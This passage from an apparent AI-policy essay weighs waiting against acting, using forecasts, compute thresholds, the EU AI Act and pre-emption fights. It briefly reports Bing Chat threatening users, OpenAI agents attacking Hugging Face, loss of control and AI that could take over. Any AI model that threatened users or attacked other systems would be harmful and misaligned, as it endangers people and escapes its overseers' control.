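| Prepare well, then wait | 80% | (0.8 × 4) − 0.5 = 2.7 |
| Prepare less well, then wait | 60% | (0.6 × 4) − 0.5 = 1.9 |

Good preparation is better than either acting at once or simply waiting. With the weaker preparation, the government would do slightly better to act now, despite the 40% risk of harm. So someone who favours preparation needs to show that it will produce answers soon enough, not just that it will be useful.

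The results depend heavily on what happens if no verdict arrives. If the legislature could still pass the policy then, it would lose nothing by waiting, because it could still get the 2 units it would have had at the start. Flynn's advice is most convincing if something like this is true. But klevanoff, who replied to him, thought other people would have made the important choices by then. The results also depend on whether the legislature can repeal the policy. If it could drop a harmful policy as soon as it received a bad verdict, and the policy had done little damage by then, acting now with a 30% chance of a timely verdict would be worth (0.3 × 4) + (0.7 × 2) = 2.6 units.

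The quality of the research matters just as much. If the verdict were right only 60% of the time, following it would be worth 2 units, the same as acting now, so the study would add nothing even if it were free and instant. Real policies are more complicated than this, and nobody knows the value of *p* for any of them. It depends on how much time is left, how quickly governments can build the means to learn, and whether companies let them see the evidence.

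### Forecasts that cannot be compared, and some that can

Forecasters often have different events in mind, and the wording of a question can greatly change their answers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job too, so the wording of the questions probably explains most of the 69-year gap.

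AI Impacts asked researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Their overall forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task barely changed between the first two surveys, from 2061 to 2060, but moved to 2047 in the third, after ChatGPT's release. Individual answers still varied widely. A government that waited from 2016 to 2022 for researchers to settle on a date would have learned almost nothing, and one that relied on the 2022 forecast would have had to revise its plans a year later.

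A smaller comparison gives a little more hope that forecasters will come to agree. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected it much sooner than Erdil did. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, points out that all three forecasts covered a wide range of years and overlapped considerably. Since then Kokotajlo and Erdil have moved closer together, Kokotajlo to later dates and Erdil to earlier ones. But Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is still 2045, and three forecasters are too few to show that experts in general are converging.

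Expected timelines have also shortened. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that "short" timelines once meant ten to twenty years and "long" ones more than thirty. Many people known for long timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. Over five years, the average forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about fifty years away to about five. The range of opinion has narrowed in that fewer people expect to have several decades, which weakens the case for waiting. If the forecasts are right, governments have much less time to learn than they had hoped, and they still don't know when AGI will arrive.

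### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord thinks everyone should spread their expectations over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines, because so many well-informed people disagree. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away.

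Even Kokotajlo, whose name people associate with very early dates, is less certain than they assume. He forecasts AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a somewhat different event from Ord's. The single most likely year on his forecast is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential terms:

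| When it happens | Kokotajlo's chance |
|---|---|
| The present term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| The next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A policymaker who heard only "2030" would miss nearly all of this, and she might conclude in 2031 that the people who warned her had been wrong.

Ord warns officials against misusing such uncertainty in two ways. One is to pick whichever date suits them because no expert can rule it out. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date is clear. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until events are already happening, when only the crudest responses will be left. People may not even agree that AGI has arrived. In February 2026 an article in Nature argued that existing AI already counted as AGI,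 but Ord would set a somewhat higher standard.

This is a strong objection to waiting until we know the date, but a weaker one to waiting for other kinds of answers, because a legislature can often decide without knowing the date. Ball changed his mind about regulation because of OpenAI's o1, even though he was still unsure of the date. Researchers can test whether a model helps amateurs make a virus, or whether a safeguard stops them. The chance of answering questions like these in time may well be above one half.

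For some policies, though, the date transformative AI arrives affects whether they do good or harm. Export controls may keep advanced chips from China for several years, which could matter a great deal if transformative AI comes in 2028. But they also encourage China to build its own chip industry. By 2035, Ord notes, China would have had 13 years to do so, and the controls might have helped it get ahead. The officials who drafted the controls considered this danger but focused on earlier dates. Testing current models can't settle which effect will matter more.

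Ord wants governments to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, when they would be least prepared, by giving that possibility somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. He worries that people who already work on AI risk may focus too much on early arrival and neglect projects that need time. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that period, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. The same calculation applies to a new government agency, assuming the agency would be useless after transformative AI arrived. On Kokotajlo's forecast, an agency that needed five years would probably be too late.

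### From a decision to a working institution

Winter and Bullock assume that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee transformative AI. Three bodies set up since 2023 allow a rough check of this assumption. Britain set up a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute and is now called the AI Security Institute. The United States set up its own institute within the Department of Commerce, and the European Commission set up the AI Office.

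| | Decision | Body in place | First results |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | April 2023: £100 million for a taskforce | November 2023: institute launched | May 2024: first test results published |
| United States | November 2023: institute announced | February 2024: director named | November 2024: first joint test with Britain published |
| European Union | January 2024: Commission decides to create the office | June 2024: office organised into units | August 2026: first formal requests for information |

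The British and American institutes took 13 and 12 months to publish tests of advanced models, so a determined government can build some technical capacity in about a year. But their access to models depended on agreements with the companies, and neither institute had the power to demand a model or stop a company from releasing one. The American institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, nine months after the government announced the institute.

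The European office took 31 months to send its first formal requests. Most of that time is weak evidence of how quickly the Commission could recruit, because the AI Act itself delayed the office's enforcement powers. The office also did other work while it waited, such as overseeing a code of practice for developers. But a legislature that wants binding powers has to allow time to agree on a law and phase it in, which took more than five years for the AI Act.

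Winter and Bullock are therefore right about legal authority and too pessimistic about a basic testing team. These are only three cases, all from rich governments, and Britain and the US founded their institutes after a burst of public interest in AI. A government that started during a crisis might move faster, but it would have to compete with others for the same few experts.

Capacity can also disappear faster than governments build it. President Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI in January 2025, and in June his administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its emphasis. The institute survived, but a government that builds a team now cannot be sure of still having it when the important questions arise. In the invented example, preparation permanently raised the chance of a timely verdict, but in reality successive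 governments have to keep supporting and funding it.

### How much evidence should come before a law?

Even a well-staffed agency has to decide how much proof it needs before acting. This became a public dispute in 2024, when California was considering SB 1047. The publication Transformer noted a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy", often from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. The phrase implied that the bill wasn't based on evidence.

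*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, September 2024) gave the most careful version of this view. The 17 scholars wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard, because a law based on a misunderstanding of the risk may do more harm than good. They proposed research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. They also wanted tests and reporting to give early warning of dangerous models. Finally, they suggested a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a certain ability, with policy responses. With such a blueprint, people who disagreed about whether a danger would appear could still agree on what to do if it did.

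Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that a high standard of evidence can stop the evidence from appearing. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an engineer's worried email may help an opponent in court. If a government waits for evidence that companies have good reason not to record, it may wait a very long time.

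Casper and his co-authors argue that the evidence is biased in other ways too. Researchers study harms that are easy to measure, and many work for AI companies or have taken money from them. A record of safe operation can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. Such biases make a verdict less likely to be right, so waiting is less valuable even if the verdict arrives on time.

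They also pointed out that five of the 17 scholars had ties to companies, including Meta and several AI start-ups, that the 2024 statement did not disclose. The group later added a note saying that several members had unlisted affiliations, but it still did not name the companies. Readers should have been told about these ties. The ties don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check it carefully.

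The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. They draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because the less a government knows, the more it gains from making developers report what they know.

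They list 15 aims for rules of this second kind, such as registers of frontier models, independent risk assessments, records of computing use and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 as of February 2025, while Britain and the United States had each adopted only one, a government institute. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York have since passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risks.

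The distinction is less clear in practice. A law that requires an independent assessment before release looks like a process rule, but it can delay a product for months if there are few qualified assessors. Casper and his co-authors answer that the leading companies have already promised to do much of what they propose, and that registering a model requires little more than paperwork. This is convincing for registration but less so for the more demanding items on their list. They also respond to the worry that reports will lead to stricter laws, arguing that if this happens, it will be because the reports persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy ought to work.

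By July 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Bommasani and a slightly larger group, who disclosed their commercial ties, published a fuller proposal, which Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* presented as an alternative to being paralysed by a lack of evidence. They asked governments to require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, to monitor harm after release and to protect independent researchers who test models in good faith. Those researchers sometimes have to bypass a model's safeguards to study them, which usually violates the company's terms of service. Much of the proposal overlaps with the list in the reply. The two sides still disagree about how strong the evidence has to be before a government forbids something, and the distinction between process and substance doesn't settle that.

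### Evidence about harms that have not happened

Governor Newsom asked for expert advice in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill but rejected the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence. They pointed out that people could predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They also accepted as evidence simulations, tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies.

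One of the comparisons the California experts make is with the internet. Its designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another, and researchers were already warning about weak security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and disrupted 5 to 10% of those machines within a day. By the time businesses and the public depended on the internet, its basic design was very hard to change. The experts conclude that governments can act easily only for a limited time.

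But Thierer used the same technology to argue for leaving inventors alone, and the California experts agree that the early design brought great benefits. Nobody can test whether stricter security would have prevented most of the damage or slowed the whole network down. The example shows that early choices can last for decades, but not which choices a government should make.

Their tobacco example is more relevant to waiting. Studies strongly linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, but the US did not put a warning on cigarette packets until 1966. In the meantime, manufacturers paid for statements that stressed uncertainty, although their own research confirmed the danger. Scientists had the answer in time to save many lives, but the companies kept the public from relying on it. The California experts argue that governments should have somebody independent check what companies say. They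 do not accuse AI developers of behaving as the tobacco companies did, and many developers publish safety frameworks.

Three months of waiting had also evidently given the experts information that a legislature could use. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, and reported that evidence had grown in between that models might help novices with biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and that people might lose control of AI. In April OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In May Anthropic added stronger safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

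It had not produced a definite answer. Anthropic acted on a danger that it could neither confirm nor rule out, and a legislature that insisted on confirmation would still have been waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that experts will ever agree on the largest risks, because they start from different worldviews that new data are unlikely to reconcile. Narayanan had also signed the 2024 statement, whose signatories hoped that scientists could work towards a consensus. If his later view is right, a government can expect better evidence about particular models and safeguards, but it should not wait for the experts to agree.

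## Do early rules survive changes in how AI is built?

A government that acts before the experts agree has to describe the technology in law, and the description may soon be wrong. Ball opposes most early regulation partly for this reason. Some AI rules governments wrote in 2023 and 2024 are now old enough to test his worry. Several of them relied on measuring how much computation a developer uses to train a model.

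### How a compute threshold works

A compute threshold is a legal trigger set at some total number of simple calculations, or operations, used to train a model. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A developer would need about 26,000 of them for 20 weeks to reach 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler estimate that this much computation would cost $70 million, using a rather low rental price for newer chips, and that 10²⁵ operations would cost $7 million.

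Legislators would presumably prefer to regulate dangerous models directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer can estimate how much computation a model will need before training starts, because it has to plan and pay for the chips. The figure is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. A developer who cuts computation to escape the law will usually end up with a weaker model. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, which cannot afford such large training runs.

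The measure's weakness is that training computation is only loosely connected to risk, which is why Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy." More computation usually lowers a model's error rate, a lower error rate usually brings new abilities, and new abilities usually bring more risk. Heim and Koessler would use training computation only to pick out the models that regulators should look at, and let tests of those models decide which safeguards the developer needs. They accepted that the connection might weaken, but expected this to happen gradually. They also thought that improvements made after the main training run were unlikely to make a model more capable than others trained with far more computation.

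### Three thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, safety tests and protection against theft. The order was meant for future models, and as of July 2024 nobody had officially reported a model above the general threshold.

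The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, which a handful of existing models had probably passed. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that any general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

California's vetoed SB 1047 used the American figure and added a second test, that the computation cost more than $100 million. Inside Global Tech explains that the cost test was meant to exclude models from small companies.

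| | Trigger | Who could change the trigger | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | Over 10²⁶ operations | The Commerce Secretary | Revoked, January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Over 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission | In force |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million | A state agency, for the operations only | Vetoed, September 2024 |

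President Trump revoked the American order for political reasons before changes in technology could make it obsolete. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that no model had passed 10²⁶ by the end of 2024 and that about seven would by the end of 2025, so the revocation came just as the order was about to cover finished models. The FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold, and so did a Utah bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). American legislators have not picked a new figure despite three years of rapid change, which is a small example of the path dependence that Flynn feared.

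### DeepSeek and the $100 million test

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, a model roughly as good as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that Meta used 30.84 million hours of chip time on its model, while DeepSeek used only 2.788 million, on inferior chips. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that V3 took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A model close to the best in the world was therefore below both regulatory thresholds, at less than a third of the EU's and about 3% of the American one.

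The EU was better prepared for this than the United States. The Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk even if its training used fewer than 10²⁵ operations, on evidence such as the number of its users or the quality of its training data. The Biden order included no similar way to cover an individual model like V3, although the Commerce Secretary could have lowered the threshold for all models.

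Winter and Bullock argue that DeepSeek made the cost test in California's SB 1047 more or less obsolete within months, because the company apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for V3, the base of its reasoning model R1. If the bill had become law, California would have needed another bill to change the test's dollar threshold.

The usual objection is that $6 million was not the real cost. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, and states that this leaves out earlier research and test runs. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another openly published model, warns that single figures like this miss much of the work. Some people also doubted that DeepSeek's numbers were honest.

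Most of this is irrelevant to SB 1047. According to the bill's text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the test counted only the market price of the computation used to train the model, not salaries or, apparently, failed experiments. So DeepSeek's narrow figure is close to the one California would have used. That figure would have to be 18 times too low for V3 to reach $100 million.

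But the bill would have missed V3 even without the cost test, because a model had to meet both tests to be covered and V3 fell far short of 10²⁶ operations. The cost test would have mattered later. From 2027 a state agency was to update the number of operations every year, but it could not change the dollar figure, which would only rise with inflation. If the agency had responded to DeepSeek by lowering the threshold to 10²⁴, V3 would have met the computation test but still not been covered, because it cost too little.

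Falling prices would also have raised the threshold, measured in operations, without a vote. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. They cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, $100 million would buy almost 3 × 10²⁶ operations two years later.

Winter and Bullock are therefore right that fixing the dollar figure in a statute was a mistake, but "obsolete" is too strong. The bill would still have covered the most expensive training runs, which were its intended targets. It would have missed models that imitated the best ones at lower cost, and whether that matters depends on how dangerous a model slightly behind the best can be.

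### Computation at the time of use

Cheaper training weakens a threshold slowly, and a regulator can respond by lowering it. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which came out a few months after Heim and Koessler's paper, are a harder problem because a training threshold doesn't count the extra computation they use to answer each question.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) offers a rule of thumb that using ten times as much computation to answer each question improves a model about as much as training it with five times as much computation. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations used 10,000 times as much computation per question, that would be four tenfold increases, each worth about a fivefold increase in training. The model should then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is six times the American threshold, even though its own training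 used only a tenth of the EU's threshold.

Ord says the comparison has limits. Many techniques stop helping after a certain point, even if the model runs for longer. Extra computation helps most with problems whose answers can be checked, such as those in mathematics and programming, and it adds to the cost of every use. But a person who wants to do serious harm may need only a few very good answers. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research tool might already outperform a model trained with 10²⁶ operations while staying below that figure itself.

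Regulators could also count computation at the time of use, but then whether a model was regulated could change from day to day, depending on how much computation somebody used to run it. Another option, suggested by Ord, is to add a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He admits that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. Nobody seems to have tried it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's Act, the revoked American order and a voluntary British code, and reports that none of them imposes duties based on computation at the time of use.

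The EU's drafters did guard against a related problem, which is that developers can use a reasoning model to write training material for its successor. The Act's preamble counts that computation, along with later fine-tuning, towards the successor's total. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only the main training run, since fine-tuning usually added about 1%. Their advice made sense for the models of early 2024, but the EU's approach looks better now.

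Thresholds can also cover too much. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts about 165 models above the EU's figure by the end of 2028, up from 24 at the end of 2024. Many of the 165 will be far from the frontier. A developer can ask the Commission to exempt a model, but has to prove that it lacks high-impact capabilities, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The same forecast puts 24 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2026, so regulators can still use either figure to find the companies with the largest training runs. The compute threshold still works tolerably well as a first filter, though it would have been a poor way to decide which models to ban.

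### How Europe's AI Act met ChatGPT

The EU had already needed to rewrite its AI law once. The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what people use them for. Software that screens job applicants was high-risk, for example, and a spam filter was not. This was a sensible way to avoid tying the law to a particular technology, since a hiring tool can discriminate however it is built. But a model like the one behind ChatGPT has no single purpose. It can both screen applicants and filter spam, and the company that trained it may not know which of these its customers use it for.

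ChatGPT appeared while the Parliament and the member states were still negotiating, so they could add rules for general-purpose models before they finished. *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the result as a parallel regime based on training computation. It warns that this regime may lock in particular technologies and business models, and may not reliably track risk. The EU was lucky with its timing, because an Act passed a year or two earlier would have contained almost nothing about the most important AI products in the world.

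The part of the Act that depended least on technology was then delayed. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* reports that companies lacked the technical standards they needed and that governments were late to name the national authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a set of amendments, the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. High-risk systems such as hiring tools now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned. AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

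So the rules that negotiators had added late went ahead on time, while the EU's original, carefully neutral rules were delayed by a shortage of standards and officials. People who fear early law usually worry about a different problem, that the technology will change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Omnibus only postponed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems.

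The rules on general-purpose models got an early test when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, shortly before the Commission could enforce those rules. Nobody drafting a law in 2021 had such an attack in mind, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) calls the attack an example of the systemic risk the Act was designed to address. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Europe had already put into law much of what Amodei asked for in September. The duties to assess serious risks and report serious incidents have held up better than the numerical threshold that triggers them, probably because they describe outcomes to avoid and leave the method open.

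### Cassettes and refrigerators

Winter and Bullock give the Audio Home Recording Act as an example of a law that later events made outdated. Record companies feared digital audio tape because it let people make perfect copies of an album. In October 1992 Congress required digital recorders to contain a system that blocked copies of copies. Manufacturers and importers also had to pay 2% of the price of each recorder, and 3% of the price of blank tapes and discs, into a fund for musicians and the music industry.

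The Act's definition of a recorder left out ordinary computers. By the late 1990s people were copying music on their computers as MP3 files, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was not a recorder either, so its maker owed nothing under the Act. Congress had regulated a type of machine, so the law did not cover the same copying done on other devices. The Act has done little visible harm since, because it applied to so few products. An AI law with the same flaw could do more harm if officials relied on it and its definition left out the dangerous systems.

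The Montreal Protocol was also written early, when scientists still disagreed about what had caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments agreed that, from mid-1998, industrialised countries would cut their use of five CFCs, chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans, to half the 1986 level. The treaty required expert panels to review the evidence at least every four years. As the evidence grew stronger, governments agreed in 1990 to end the use of these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. They have now phased out about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting substances.

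The treaty could change this fast because its members can tighten the limit on a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The change binds every member, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

This is probably the best model for an early AI treaty, but the ozone negotiators had an easier subject. Officials can count tonnes of CFCs, and a tonne does the same damage in any year, whereas algorithms improve, so a training run of 10²⁵ operations produces a more capable model than it would have a year earlier. Chemical companies also found substitutes for CFCs, but a developer who has to give up a powerful model may have no harmless substitute that does the same work.

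### Rules designed to change

Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and revise the definition regularly, because agencies can act faster than legislatures. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the EU's threshold, which the Commission can change unless the Parliament or the member states object. The drawbacks are that a company may start a training run under one rule and finish it under another, and that unelected officials decide who is regulated. Winter and Bullock would limit the second drawback by narrowing the agency's powers.

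California's legislators have been less willing to keep definitions flexible. Early versions of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think the cost test was added to reassure start-ups. In SB 53, its successor, which became law, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust a definition by regulation. The California State Assembly lists this among several concessions to opponents. A flexible definition may be good design, but it is easy to give up in negotiations because companies understandably dislike a law whose scope can be extended next year.

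**If-then commitments.** A legislature can also write a rule now that takes effect only if a specified condition is met. For example, a developer might have to guard a model's weights against foreign intelligence services only if tests show that the model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus. If tests never show this, the rule costs companies little. A compute threshold is a simple version, with a condition that is easy to check but only loosely related to danger. A better condition is harder to check because somebody has to decide which test counts and what score is too high. Whoever decides this largely controls when the rule applies. If the developer decides, it has a reason not to test thoroughly. If an agency decides, companies cannot be sure in advance when the duty will start, and voters have approved a response without knowing what will trigger it.

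**Review and expiry dates.** A review clause requires officials to reconsider a law, but not to change it. An expiry clause is stronger because the law ends unless legislators renew it, but they may renew or drop it for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994 and let the ban lapse in 2004. It also set expiry dates for many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of those powers permanent. An expiry date also gives companies a reason to delay expensive safeguards and lobby against renewal. For an AI law, an expiry date works best if a lapse would do little harm.

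**Rules for companies.** SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million in an earlier version. A rule that applies to companies rather than models avoids a problem that Winter and Bullock describe in the EU, where it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one with all the duties that follow. The rule also applies whether a company's progress comes from training or from longer reasoning. Companies know whether they are covered, and elected legislators can set the revenue figure themselves. But revenue is an even cruder guide to danger than computation, so a small laboratory with a brilliant idea might face almost no duties. SB 53 also keeps a compute threshold, so it would miss an efficient model like V3 from a company of any size.

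All of these designs still require guessing, but they change who makes the next guess and how soon. Ability tests and revenue thresholds fail in different circumstances, so a law that applied to any developer who met either one would be less likely to become outdated, though it would also cover more companies that pose no danger.

### Deciding not to regulate can bind too

People who fear premature rules sometimes want to stop anyone from writing them. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

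The moratorium would have lasted until about 2035, the latest of the median dates *AI 2027* gives for superhuman AI. It required no guess about training methods, but it did depend on the forecast that for ten years no danger would appear that states ought to handle themselves. Congress could have repealed it, but that would have been as hard as repealing a bad regulation, since it would have taken majorities in both houses and usually the president's signature.

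The Trump administration then tried to get a similar result without a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act, already conflict with federal rules and therefore give way. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

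No court has settled the matter, but the pressure may already have affected state legislation. A Utah bill on frontier AI passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons for the change, since businesses had also objected to the original law.

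Technology companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule. Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA told the panel Keith reported on that states may define AI products differently, and that small firms would find it hardest to keep up. CCIA's chief economist estimates that pre-emption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on his own assumptions.

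In Congress, pre-emption proposals have become narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June. Its pre-emption would have expired after three years, which makes it an adaptive rule of sorts, but 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which the same two representatives introduced in July, would stop states from adding duties for developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. These areas were also the core of the Utah bill.

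On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses, Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. States could adopt stricter rules, and the federal law would override only weaker ones. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte has not agreed to this and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

A federal floor is the better choice for legislators who doubt their own understanding of the technology. If Congress chooses the wrong threshold, or writes its audit rules for a kind of model that nobody builds any more, a state can cover what it missed. But companies lose the uniform rules they wanted, and judges would presumably have to decide when a state law that differs from the federal one is more protective. Trahan had not published the full text of her new version by the end of November, so it is not yet clear how she would have them decide.

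## Does early engagement change what governments do, and when does it backfire?

People fight over thresholds and pre-emption because they expect to influence what legislators decide. Nobody has measured how often people who approach governments early about a new technology succeed. Two cases from nuclear history and two from recent AI policy are well documented, but it is hard to separate the effects of the early work from those of other events at the time.

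### The Nunn-Lugar programme

Funders often cite the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons as a success. According to Open Philanthropy, the programme had eliminated thousands of warheads, 926 intercontinental missiles and 498 missile sites by 2013. *Nunn-Lugar Report*, by the historian Benjamin Soskis (2013), also lists 155 bombers, 32 nuclear submarines and 960 tonnes of chemical weapons eliminated by 2009.

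The work began long before anyone was planning for a Soviet collapse. In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, started paying for research on how to avoid a nuclear war between the superpowers. In 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million for related work. Carnegie also ran meetings where Ashton Carter of Harvard and William Perry of Stanford got to know Senators Nunn and Lugar. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, Carter's team wrote a study of what might happen to its weapons.

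Nunn and Les Aspin, a member of the House, had already tried to pass a law that autumn. Their proposal combined humanitarian aid with help on the weapons, and many in Congress saw it as a gift to an old enemy. On 19 November, six days after Nunn and Aspin gave up, Carter briefed Nunn and Lugar and then stayed behind with their aides to draft a new bill. Two days later he briefed 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the bill that month by 86 votes to 8. NTI (2012), an organisation Nunn co-founded, points out that President George H. W. Bush signed it two weeks before the Soviet Union collapsed.

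Nunn told a Clinton White House forum in 1995 that the study had "an astounding effect." Several accounts that Soskis reviewed treat the failed bill as a control for judging the study's effect, since some senators who had opposed that bill voted for the new one after hearing Carter. But the new bill was also narrower and had a respected Republican sponsor, and Soviet experts had come to Washington to ask for help.

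It is also unclear whose idea the programme was. The Commonwealth Club credits the scholars at Harvard and Stanford. Lugar told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that his interest went back to arms talks in Geneva in 1986. Carter and Perry themselves wrote that the senators' aides were already working on a similar scheme. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have got such a law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. But much of his evidence comes from participants and Carnegie, who had reasons to remember the study as decisive.

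Soskis thinks the lost time might have left some nuclear material unsecured. That is possible, but the four states that inherited the weapons took up to two years to agree to the programme, and the Pentagon was slow to spend the money. A law passed in the spring of 1992 might have achieved nearly as much, if Congress had been willing to approve money for Russia in an election year.

The case therefore supports one kind of early work, which is building expertise and political relationships. In 1983 the foundations were funding people who understood nuclear weapons and knew the right senators, and nobody was funding a plan for a Soviet collapse. When somebody needed a plan, those people could write one quickly. The timing was also exceptionally good, since a year earlier there would probably have been no bill, even though Carter would have had the same knowledge.

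### The Baruch Plan

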